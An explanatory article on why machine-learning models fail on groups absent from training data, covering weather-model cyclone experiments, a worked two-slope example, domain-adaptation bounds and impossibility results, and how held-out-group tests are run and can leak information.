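# When training data leave out whole groups: why learned models fail on unseen populations, and when built-in structure helps

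## What it means for training data to leave out a group

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer adjusts to fit examples, and it can fail badly on a kind of example it was never fitted to. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the weather model FourCastNet on 37 years of global weather, leaving out every snapshot with a strong tropical cyclone (Category 3 to 5). They then tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest class. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 storms in that dataset lie below 970 hectopascals, but the model's forecasts barely dropped below 980. Yet on everyday global weather, it scored about as well as a version trained on the full record.

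The same thing can happen wherever data fall into groups. A program that predicts how RNA molecules fold may have learned from a few well-studied RNA families, a genetic risk score from mostly people of European ancestry, and a tumour detector from slides prepared at a handful of hospitals. Even if a model has learned the pattern in its training data well, that pattern may not hold for other molecules, people or hospitals.

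Newer AI forecasting models have come out since the cyclone experiment, which deliberately removed part of the record. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best of these models located storms more accurately than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 cyclones they evaluated from 2025, but it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

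### The terms

A group is a set of examples with a common origin or structure: an RNA family, an ancestry, a style of image, a river region. Machine-learning papers usually say "domain" or "environment", which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define as the distribution that supplies the data, meaning the pattern of how often each combination of input and answer turns up. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring groups, write the training data as a mixture:

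P(train) = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_D P_D

Here each P is the distribution of one group and each q is that group's share. The data a model is used on are another mixture with its own shares. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use. Examples from the training distribution are in-distribution, and examples from any other are out-of-distribution. An omitted group has a share of zero in training and more than zero in use.

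Most models come from pooled training, formally called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the parameters with the lowest average error over all training examples, regardless of group. Since every example counts equally, a group with a very large share can largely decide what the model learns, which makes it a dominant group. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this that does not require the model to be simple. If the smaller group contributes little enough to the total error, each solution of pooled training lies close to a solution for the majority alone. In one image classifier whose minority made up about 3% of the data, the two sets of parameters differed by only 0.6%. Getting from the majority's solution to the pooled one still took some 470 further passes through the data, because the error provided such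 a weak signal for adjusting the parameters.

Zero-shot transfer means using a trained model on a new group with no further training on labelled examples from it. Domain generalisation is the broader task of building models that do well on groups absent from training. Researchers measure success with a held-out-group test, in which they use every example from one or more groups only for scoring, never for training. The score becomes meaningless if there is leakage, which means that information about the held-out group reaches the model by another route, for instance because someone chose among several models by their results on that group. In one such test, Koh and colleagues trained a tumour detector that scored 93.2% on new slides from its training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a hospital outside the training set. A plain average can hide a gap of that size, so many papers report worst-group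 accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

Two more terms describe what might help a model generalize to a new group. Coverage is how far the training data extend into that group's region of inputs and structures. A structural prior is an assumption about the problem that a designer builds into a model before training, such as a conservation law, a model of a molecule's energy or a symmetry. One form of symmetry is equivariance, which means that transforming the input, such as by rotating it, transforms the output in a matching way.

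### Rare, absent but similar, absent and different

"The model does poorly on this group" can describe quite different situations, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

The group may be present but rare, which still gives the model some examples to learn from. In the full weather record, only about 5% of snapshots contained a tropical low below 970 hectopascals. With those snapshots in training, FourCastNet forecast the 20 Category 5 storms fairly well, though with a consistent bias towards making them too weak.

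A group may also be absent from the training data but resemble groups that are present. Sun and colleagues tested this too, by removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. FourCastNet then forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm they tested in that basin, and for 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific it did about as well as with the full record. Strong cyclones in other basins have much the same dynamics. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that two AI models forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in their training data. The proposed explanation is that similar events had happened elsewhere in the training record. Koh and colleagues also found no substantial drop in how well a classifier recognised objects in driving scenes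 from new places and in new weather.

An event that a report calls "unprecedented" may still resemble cases in a model's training data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes against the leading physics-based system of that kind. The AI systems kept their lead on heat and cold beyond the local records of the previous 43 years, but their advantage on wind faded for the more extreme records. This is good evidence about extremes, but it is a weaker test than removing a whole group from training, because a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary somewhere else.

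The hardest case is a group that is absent from the training data and follows a different rule, so that the same input has a different correct answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of proteins that regulate genes, which attach to DNA and combine with different partner proteins in different types of cell. A protein may therefore bind the same stretch of DNA in one cell type but not in another. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) distinguishes X-shifts, in which the inputs change, from Y|X-shifts, in which the relation between input and answer changes. Under a Y|X-shift, the training data may hold little information about the new group.

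The opening failure is hard to classify, because physics does not change at 970 hectopascals. The trimmed record still contained plenty of middle-latitude storms with pressures that low, but those storms draw on a different mechanism and their winds are less closely tied to pressure, so they did not help. The record lacked any example of strong tropical dynamics. The failure also does not show that models trained on weaker storms always fail on stronger ones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a model that generates artificial rainstorms and that produced storms in the range its makers had withheld from training.

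Nobody can tell from the training data alone whether an omitted group resembles the included ones, because the data contain no examples from it. Finding out requires outside knowledge or a test on the group itself.

A model's low score on a group does not prove that the group was missing from the training data. Koh and colleagues used records of police stops in New York to study how well a model could predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon actually had one. The model did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training separately on the groups with the worst results did not close the gap. The more likely cause was noisier data for those groups, possibly a result of biased policing.

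"Subpopulation shift" has two senses. Koh and colleagues use it when every test group appears in training and only the proportions change. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses it when the test groups are entirely absent from training, as when a model that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers has to recognise Dalmatians. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers both, using "attribute imbalance" for groups that are scarce in training and "attribute generalization" for groups with no training examples. Real datasets can fall between these cases, since a group may turn up in training only a handful of times, so the number to look for in any paper is the test group's share of the training data.

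### A worked example with two slopes

A small calculation isolates the mechanism. Suppose the output is a slope times the input, with no noise, and the input has mean 0 and variance 1 in every group. The slope is 1 in 90% of the data and −1 in the other 10%. The model is a straight line through the origin with an adjustable slope, b.

On the large group the model's error for an input x is (1 − b)x, and the average of x² is 1, so the mean squared error is (1 − b)². On the small group it is (1 + b)². Pooled training minimises the average over everything:

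0.9(1 − b)² + 0.1(1 + b)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.8(1 − b) = 0.2(1 + b), so b = 0.8. The mean squared error is then 0.2² = 0.04 on the large group and 1.8² = 3.24 on the small one. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 on both groups, so the fitted model does worse on the small group than a model that ignores its input.

The slope of 0.8 is the average of 1 and −1, weighted by each group's share. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives the same result for mixtures of any number of linear groups. The weighted average holds here because the inputs vary equally in both groups. If p is the small group's share, the pooled slope is 1 − 2p.

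| Small group's share of training data | Fitted slope | Error on large group | Error on small group | Average training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 3.92 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When the small group is removed from the training data, training error falls to zero, but error on that group rises to 4. Anyone who watched only the training error would think the model had improved.

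This failure differs from textbook overfitting, in which a model fits the random noise in its sample and so does worse on fresh examples from the same distribution. This example has no noise, and the model has only one parameter, so it has very little flexibility. With the small group left out of training, its error on fresh examples from the large group is exactly zero, so an ordinary test on randomly held-back data would not reveal the problem. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) points out, for the same kind of set-up, that a linear model can be right for each group and still wrong for the mixture of the two.

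Collecting more data, the usual remedy for overfitting, also fails if the new data come from the dominant group. If a training set has 90 examples of slope 1 and 10 of slope −1, adding another 900 of slope 1 reduces the small group's share to 1%. The average error falls ninefold, from 0.36 to 0.04, but the small group's error rises from 3.24 to 3.92. If the small group was absent to begin with, adding examples of slope 1 leaves the fitted slope at 1 and the group's error at 4.

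### What might help

According to Mucsányi and colleagues, models tend to generalise well when they have enough data, suitable built-in assumptions and a distribution that stays the same. Leaving a group out of the training data breaks the last condition. Researchers have tried to compensate with broader data, different training methods and built-in structure, and the two-slope example gives a first idea of what each can do.

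Wider data means examples from the missing group, or from groups like it. In the example, adding these is enough only if something in the input identifies the group. Let a marker g be 1 for the large group and −1 for the small one. The true rule is then g times x, and a model that can represent that product can fit both groups exactly. Without the marker, even equal shares of the two groups leave a one-slope model at b = 0, with an error of 1 on everyone. Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with the DNA-binding data. Even with every cell type in training, they could not train a model that worked across all of them at once, and they suspected that the model or its inputs were not rich enough. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based simulations to supply the missing examples of gray swans, which are events that are possible but absent from the record.

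Some training methods keep the data and change the objective. For instance, counting each small-group example nine times moves the slope from 0.8 to 0, which cuts the small group's error from 3.24 to 1 and raises the large group's from 0.04 to 1. This can't work when the data contain no examples from the group, and Sun and colleagues make the same objection to weighting as a remedy for unseen storms. Other methods search for a rule that holds across several training groups, in the hope that it will also hold for a new one.

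Built-in structure helps only if it supplies what the data lack. Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing a known balance between wind and pressure would help the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms to forecast them. Its forecasts violated that balance near the centre of strong storms, but the version trained on the full record violated it about as badly and still forecast the storms fairly well.

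In the two-slope example, a designer could build in the assumption that changing the sign of g changes the sign of the output. The model would then learn a slope of 1 from the large group, apply a slope of −1 to the omitted group, and make no error. But if the omitted group's slope were also 1, the same assumption would produce an error of 4, while pooled training without it would make no error.

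## What theory says about groups never seen in training

The basic obstacle to learning about unseen groups is that two rules can agree on every training group but disagree on an omitted one. The training data then provide no basis for choosing between them. In the two-slope example, the assumption about g fitted the training data equally well whether or not it was right for the omitted group.

An example with two yes-or-no features shows the problem. A program has to tell cows from camels by the animal's shape and the background, which is grass or sand. In every training group, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The omitted group reverses this, with equal numbers of cows on sand and camels on grass. A rule assigns one of two labels to each of the four combinations of shape and background, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training groups contain only two of these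 combinations, and four of the 16 rules label both correctly.

| Rule that fits all the training data | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Error on the omitted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | cow | camel | 0% |
| Go by background | camel | cow | 100% |
| "Cow" only if shape and background both suggest it | camel | camel | 50% |
| "Cow" if either suggests it | cow | cow | 50% |

More photographs of the same kind, or more training groups of the same kind, leave the same four rules standing.

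No method can guarantee accuracy on an omitted group without an assumption that connects that group to the ones in training. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that for any classifier, there is a conceivable group in which every label is the opposite of the classifier's prediction.

### The divergence bound

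The classic guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a source group, which supplies the labelled training data, and a target group, where the model will be used. For every rule h in a set of candidate rules,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is the familiar term, which anyone can estimate from labelled source data.

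The divergence, d, depends only on the inputs. Any two candidate rules disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of candidates. The shape rule and the background rule never disagree on the training groups and always disagree on the omitted group, so in that example ½d is 1, its maximum.

The last term, λ, is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint rule, the single candidate that makes this sum smallest. In the cow and camel example, λ is 0 because the shape rule is right everywhere.

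To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint rule. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source, by the definition of d. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

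For the background rule, the bound is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and the rule does get every example in the omitted group wrong. The bound can also be 1 when the target has the same inputs as the source but every label is flipped. In that case d is 0, but any rule that is right on some share of the source is wrong on the same share of the target, so its two errors add up to 1 and λ = 1. A change in the inputs raises d, and a change in the relation between input and answer can raise λ.

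A researcher can estimate d without labels by pooling inputs from the two groups and training a classifier to tell which group each input came from. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. This method requires inputs from the target group, so even d is unknown for a group with no data.

λ is a worse problem, because it includes the error of h* on the target, which can't be measured without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough labels to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a model from elsewhere. In their experiment, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. That is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of reviews rather than on the bound. As the theory suggests, models trained on products at a greater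 estimated distance from clothing had higher error on clothing reviews. But the bound was useless as a numerical guarantee there, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above the 50% error of random guessing.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

The bound applies to any rule, including one from plain training on the source. A cleverer algorithm might seem able to do better by studying unlabelled inputs from the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this cannot work in general. They looked at three common assumptions:

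- The source and target inputs have a small divergence.
- Some candidate rule has low error on both groups, so λ is small.
- The same input has the same answer in both groups, an assumption known as covariate shift.

By the bound above, small divergence and small λ are enough together. If only one of them is small, then even under covariate shift there are cases where any algorithm has at least a 50% chance of a target error of at least 50%, however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs it is given.

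One construction uses points at small equal steps along a line. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both groups. The candidate rules split the line at a threshold, and the divergence is tiny because the two sets of points alternate in such small steps. The even-numbered points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever rule it produces, the rule's target error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one case the rule is wrong at least half the time.

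The same paper shows that reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target inputs, can make predictions worse. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The candidate models predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, and the target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Plain training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only the last tenth of the source, so it predicts 0 for every target example. Reweighting favors the source examples in that last tenth, which have label 1, so it predicts 1 for every target example. Reweighting is therefore right on every target example if the target labels are 1, as in the source, and wrong on every one if they are 0, and the available data don't distinguish the two cases.

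Stronger assumptions help less than one might expect. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even when the training and target groups are closely related and a small set of candidate rules includes a perfect one for the target, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often easy to collect, but when a group is left out entirely, the data include no unlabelled examples from it either.

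These theorems rule out a guarantee that a model will transfer to an unseen group, but they do not predict failure in any particular case. Models often do transfer, as the classifier of driving scenes did in new places and weather. Such transfer depends on some similarity between the groups, and the theorems show that covariate shift alone is not enough.

### Support overlap

Suppose instead that background matches shape in only 90% of the training photographs. All four combinations of shape and background now appear, and only the shape rule labels them all correctly. If photographs had only these two yes-or-no features, the training data would be enough to determine the correct rule.

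The problem returns when features take more than two values, as they do in real data. For example, if shape s is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and background c is 1 for grass and 0 for sand, the rule "cow if s + 0.9c is above 0.95" is right on all four training combinations. A cow scores 1.9 on grass and 1 on sand, while a camel scores 0.9 on grass and 0 on sand. But in a new group with much greener backgrounds, where c = 2, a camel scores 1.8 and is misclassified as a cow. Ahuja and colleagues use an example of this form to show that a whole family of rules, each giving shape more weight than background, has zero training error. Even infinitely many training groups of this sort would not narrow the family down, so the training procedure determines which rule is learned. In this example, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps moves towards ignoring the background, but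 very slowly.

The support of a group is the region of feature values that can occur in it. Support overlap means that the new group's values lie inside the region that the training groups cover between them. Ahuja and colleagues proved that overlap in the relevant features is essential for linear classification, in which a flat boundary separates two classes. If those features occupy a limited region in training, with a gap between the classes, and new groups may lie outside that region, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest achievable error on every new group. Two boundaries with different tilts can both fit in the gap and give the same answers on the training data, but they move further apart with distance. If a new group falls between them, its correct answers depend on which boundary is the true one.

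Predicting a number with a linear formula is easier. A slope measured over a short range determines the whole line, so guarantees are possible even when the training and unseen groups do not overlap. Such guarantees exist, for example, for invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for a predictor that is optimal in every training group at once. These guarantees depend on the assumption that the relation continues as the same straight line outside the range of the data.

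The training groups must also overlap with a new group in their combinations of features. In linear classification with a gap between the classes, pooled training succeeds when the training groups cover every combination of relevant and irrelevant features that a new group can contain, even if the learned rule relies on irrelevant features. It fails when the training groups cover only the relevant features. The trimmed weather record was similarly incomplete, since it covered very low pressures and tropical storms but never the two together.

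*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) separates the conditions a rule must meet to work on all groups from those that would ensure it does. The rule must be optimal on every training group, which a researcher can check with enough data. Under the paper's assumptions, such a rule would be guaranteed to work on all groups if the training groups covered all combinations, but nobody can verify that coverage from a small number of training groups.

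### Groups drawn at random

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, take a different approach and treat the training groups as a random sample from a population of groups. They place no condition on how the groups resemble each other, and assume only that at least one candidate rule has a tolerable error on every group, say at most 30%, even if it is not the best rule for any of them. The aim is to find a rule that stays within that tolerance on all but a small share of the population.

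The number of groups needed depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. Given a tolerance τ and a margin α, a rule passes on a group if its error there is below τ − α and fails if its error is above τ. The candidate rules shatter a set of groups if, for every way of dividing the set into passes and fails, some candidate produces exactly that division. The dimension is the size of the largest set they can shatter.

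Suppose a population has two groups, the usual one and the reversed one, and shape determines the label in both. The shape rule passes both groups, and its opposite fails both. The background rule passes only the usual group, and its opposite passes only the reversed one. All four combinations of pass and fail occur, so the dimension is 2, and passing one group is no evidence of passing the other.

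The learner in this theory measures each candidate rule's error on every sampled group and picks the rule whose worst error is lowest. Pooled training minimizes average error, so it can pick a rule that does badly on some groups. Suppose one rule has an error of 0.3 on every group, while another has an error of 0 on half the groups and 0.5 on the rest. Pooled training picks the second rule because its average error is only 0.25, but the learner in this theory picks the first because its worst error is lower.

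If G is the domain shattering dimension and n is the number of sampled groups, then with probability 1 − δ the min-max learner's rule fails on a share of the population no larger than the order of

(G log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Dwork, Hu and Shao also proved that no algorithm can in general get below the order of (G + log(1/δ))/n, so the two limits differ only by a factor of log² n. The match is not quite exact, because the lower limit applies to a stricter tolerance and its proof adds a few groups to the population. The proof adds these groups because a learner designed for certain populations would need no samples at all.

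The domain shattering dimension closely parallels the VC dimension of ordinary learning theory, which is the largest number of individual inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension governs how many examples a learner needs within a single group. The domain shattering dimension is at most on the order of the VC dimension times log(1/α), and some sets of rules reach that limit. So if a finite number of examples is enough to learn within one group, a finite number of randomly drawn groups is enough to learn across the population. That number may be small, since the domain shattering dimension is at most 1 when the groups are all alike. The dimension is hard to compute for a real problem, so the formula is more useful for showing how the number of groups needed grows than for calculating it.

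*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Its predictors may answer with several labels, such as "cow or camel", and succeed on a group if the answer includes the true label often enough for every class. The paper found that, when the groups are unrestricted, linear rules on two or more features can shatter arbitrarily large sets of groups, so no number of training groups guarantees that results on them carry over to the population.

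The two results are compatible and differ largely in the margin between success and failure. Tsibulsky and colleagues use a single cut-off, whereas Dwork, Hu and Shao leave a gap of α, and their limit grows without bound as α shrinks to zero.

Restricting how groups can differ restores the guarantee. Suppose that within each class the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud whose centre and size can vary from group to group but whose shape stays fixed. A linear rule that succeeds on every training group will then, with probability 1 − δ, fail on at most a share ε of the population. With K classes and d features, this requires on the order of K²(d + log(K/δ))/ε² training groups. The restriction works because a few numbers describe each group completely. Halving ε still takes about four times as many groups.

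### How many groups, and how many examples in each

The chance that training data miss an unusual kind of group depends on how many groups are sampled, not on how many examples each group contains. If 5% of the groups in a population are of that kind, nine randomly drawn groups will include none of them with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%, even if each group supplies a million photographs. Reducing this probability below 5% takes 59 groups, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. If the kind makes up only 1% of groups, it takes 299.

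The learner also needs enough examples from each group to measure each candidate model's error on that group. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that the number needed per group falls toward a floor as the number of groups rises. Zheng's formula gives roughly 921/E + 50 examples per group for E groups, using the paper's illustrative values and an error target of 0.1. That is about 142 per group for 10 groups and 59 for 100, with a floor of 50.

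However, the derivation assumes that the pooled rule fits the training groups at least as well as each group's own best rule does, which is false when groups conflict. On two groups with the same inputs and opposite labels, any single rule averages 50% error, yet Zheng's bound on the pooled rule's excess error falls towards zero as examples accumulate. The formula is at most a rough planning aid. Zheng's bound for new groups also includes a term for their mismatch with the training groups, which more training examples do not reduce.

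### When groups are missing for a reason

The guarantees for random draws assume that the training groups were sampled at random, but real datasets come from hospitals that can afford research, populations that earlier studies recruited and rivers that already have gauges. Groups are often missing because they are remote, poor or hard to measure, and the same circumstances can make them different from the groups in the training data.

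Suppose rural clinics make up 5% of all clinics, but each draw has only a 0.1% chance of picking one. Fifty-nine draws then miss them all with probability 0.999⁵⁹, about 94%, and it takes 2,995 draws to bring that below 5%. If the chance is zero, no number of draws will include one. The guarantee is also weaker for rural clinics, because it weights failures by the chance of being drawn. A model that fails at every rural clinic adds only 0.1% to its weighted failure rate, so it can still satisfy a strict guarantee. The problem of bringing research from leading hospitals to remote communities motivated Dwork, Hu and Shao, but their theorem covers it only if remote communities have a fair chance of being sampled.

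Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the assumption that groups are drawn at random and let an adversary choose both the training groups and the new one. An absolute guarantee is then impossible, because the training groups might all be identical and the new one quite different. They therefore require only that the learner do nearly as well on the new group as the worst of the candidate models whose error is within a set limit on every training group.

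In the cow and camel example, training does not eliminate the background rule, which has 100% error on the reversed group, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 100%. Adding one training group with cows on sand and camels on grass eliminates every rule except shape, and the guarantee then limits the error to close to zero. The guarantee's strength therefore depends on how informative the training groups are, which the user has to judge.

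This framework also counts groups and examples separately. With k training groups and candidates of VC dimension V, the total number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to k × V. If the comparison also allows candidates that fail on a small share γ of the training groups, the total grows as V/γ instead, however many groups there are. At γ = 1%, 1/γ is 100, so this reduces the number of examples needed only when there are more than 100 groups. With 1,000 groups, the reduction is about tenfold, but a rule may now fail on 10 of them, and those could be the only 10 of an unusual kind. When the groups are drawn at random, allowing such failures reduces the number of labelled examples needed but not the number of groups.

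In the worst case, having a few labels from the new group barely helps. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu proved that the requirement on the training groups stays about the same until there are enough new labels to learn from the new group alone.

The random-draw theory also assumes that a single rule can perform tolerably on every group, which can be false. In the two-slope example without the marker g, even the min-max rule has a slope of 0, so it ignores the input, and drawing more groups would not change this.

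### What a structural prior changes

A structural prior removes candidate rules before any data arrive. Suppose a designer builds in the assumption that the background does not matter. Of the 16 possible rules, only four ignore the background: always answer "cow", always answer "camel", go by shape, and go by the opposite of shape. The original training groups, with every cow on grass, now eliminate all but the shape rule, which makes no errors on the reversed group. The domain shattering dimension falls from 2 to 1 because a rule that ignores the background has the same error on both groups, so it cannot pass on one and fail on the other.

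But the designer may have removed the true rule. Suppose the correct answers in the omitted group follow the background, as they might if the real task were to map habitats. The program still learns the shape rule with zero training error, but it gets every example in the omitted group wrong. The other terms in the divergence bound must account for these errors, because the source error is 0 in every row.

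| Candidate rules | Omitted group's labels follow | ½d | λ | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | shape | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The 4 that ignore background | shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 16 | background | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The 4 that ignore background | background | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The prior reduces the divergence to 0 whether or not it is correct, because no two of the remaining rules disagree more often on one group than on the other. If the prior is wrong, λ rises from 0 to 1. Without the prior, researchers could have detected the large divergence using unlabelled photographs from the omitted group. They need labels to detect a large λ, so a wrong prior can hide a risk that they could otherwise have found without labels.

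Training data reveal a wrong prior only when they contain cases that contradict it. If the training groups had included cows on sand with labels that followed the background, none of the four remaining rules would have fitted, and the training error would have stayed high. Similarly, a model with a symmetry that forces the same output on two inputs with different correct answers will get at least one of them wrong however much data it has, but the error appears in training only if both inputs occur there.

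## How held-out-group tests work and where they mislead

Theory alone cannot guarantee that a model will work on an omitted group, so researchers rely on held-out-group tests. For example, PACS, a widely used image dataset, shows seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A researcher can train a classifier on only the first three styles, then test it on sketches to measure how well it works on an unfamiliar style.

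### The procedure

1. Define the groups before seeing any results, and assign every example to one of them.
2. Remove one group entirely.
3. Train and tune models on the remaining groups. Tuning means choosing settings such as the size of the model, the speed of learning and the moment to stop.
4. Score the chosen model once on the removed group.
5. Put that group back, remove the next one and repeat the training and tuning, until every group has had its turn.
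6. Report the score for every group, along with its number of examples.

Tuning is the hard step because researchers cannot use accuracy on the removed group to choose settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes two legitimate ways to choose them. The simpler method sets aside part of each training group and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on those parts, which assumes that the new group resembles the old ones. The other method runs a smaller held-out-group test inside the training data. In PACS, which has four styles, removing one leaves three for training. For each setting, the researcher trains three models, each without one of those three styles, then chooses the setting with the highest average accuracy on the missing styles and retrains on all three. Trying 20 settings for each of the four removed styles takes 4 × (20 ×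 3 + 1) = 244 models, compared with 80 for the simpler method.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each style of PACS in turn and trained on the other styles pooled together. The models scored 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on art paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. The average, 85.7%, doesn't show that the highest and lowest scores differ by almost 20 points.

### Other ways to split the data

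| Split | What stays out of training | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random k-fold | One of k random parts of the data, in turn | Accuracy on new examples from the same groups |
| Similarity cut-off | Anything too similar to a test example | Accuracy at that distance from the training data or beyond |
| Date | Everything after a certain day | Accuracy on later data, from old and new groups |
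| Held-out group | Every example of one group | Accuracy on a group absent from training |

A random split almost never keeps a whole group out of the training data. If a group has only 10 examples and each is randomly assigned to one of five parts, the chance that all 10 land in the same part is 5 × (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in two million. Otherwise, the model trains on some of the group's examples before it is tested on others.

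How well a similarity cut-off separates groups depends on the measure of similarity. Two RNA molecules from one family can have quite different sequences, so a cut-off based on sequence may leave close relatives in both the training and test sets. A split by date is realistic for a system that will be used on future data, but it might not leave any group out of the training data. In one standard test on satellite images, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, but both sets cover the same regions.

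### How the summary changes the verdict

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.95 on a group with 900 test examples, 0.70 on a group with 90 and 0.40 on a group with 10. It gets 855 + 63 + 4 = 922 of the 1,000 examples right, so its pooled score, which describes a typical example from this mixture, is 0.92. The mean over groups, which weights each group equally, is (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.40)/3 = 0.68. The worst-group accuracy is 0.40.

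The worst-group score is also the least certain. If a model gets 4 of 10 examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 12% to 74%. Taking the minimum of several noisy scores makes a model look worse than it is. If ten groups each had 10 examples and a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest score would average about 47%.

### Leakage from relatives, tuning and pretraining

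Even after a group is removed from the training data, the remaining data can include examples closely related to the test examples. In Rotated MNIST, each group consists of handwritten digits rotated by a certain angle, and the usual version uses the same 1,000 digits at every angle. A model tested on a held-out angle has therefore already trained on the same digits at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz prevented this by using different digits for each angle.

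Training on a group similar to the held-out one can also make the test easier, even without any copying. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour usually points to the right label in some groups and to the wrong label in another. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that models did badly on a held-out group where colour was misleading 90% of the time. Adding a training group where colour was helpful did not fix this, but adding one where it was misleading 80% of the time brought the worst score much closer to the typical one, although the held-out group was still absent from training. A good score in this second test shows that a model can generalise to a new group from a similar one, which is easier than generalising from groups that all show the opposite pattern.

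Choosing among models by their scores on the held-out group favors lucky ones. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors. On a test of 100 examples, the highest score will average about 78%.

The effect can be much larger when the models really differ. Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) built an artificial task for *WOODS*, a benchmark of ten datasets of signals and events over time. The task has a shortcut that works in training and reverses in the test group. When they chose models by accuracy on the training groups, all nine training methods scored about 10% on the test group, well below the 50% of random guessing. When they chose by accuracy on the test group, invariant risk minimisation rose to 59% and a related method to 64%. Such results can show that a method can produce a good model, but a user without test-group labels could not have identified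 that model.

On natural images the leak is usually smaller. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found that tuning on one test group added between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. Requiring one model to serve three test groups at once cut the gain by 35% to 79%. Even a one-point gain matters when the methods being compared differ by about as much. Yu and colleagues also point out that researchers can leak information without breaking any rule, by narrowing the settings they search after seeing earlier results on the same benchmark.

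Pretraining is a third way for a model to encounter the held-out group. Many image classifiers start from a network already trained to label the photographs in ImageNet, a very large collection, so removing photographs from PACS does not make photographs new to the model. Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by training on the remaining groups and comparing adjusting the whole network with adjusting only its last layer, which leaves most of the pretrained network unchanged. On held-out sketches, adjusting the whole network gave 77.1% accuracy, against 45.9% for the last layer alone. On held-out photographs, the figures were 97.4% and 97.7%, so training on the remaining groups apparently added little to what the network had already learned about photographs.

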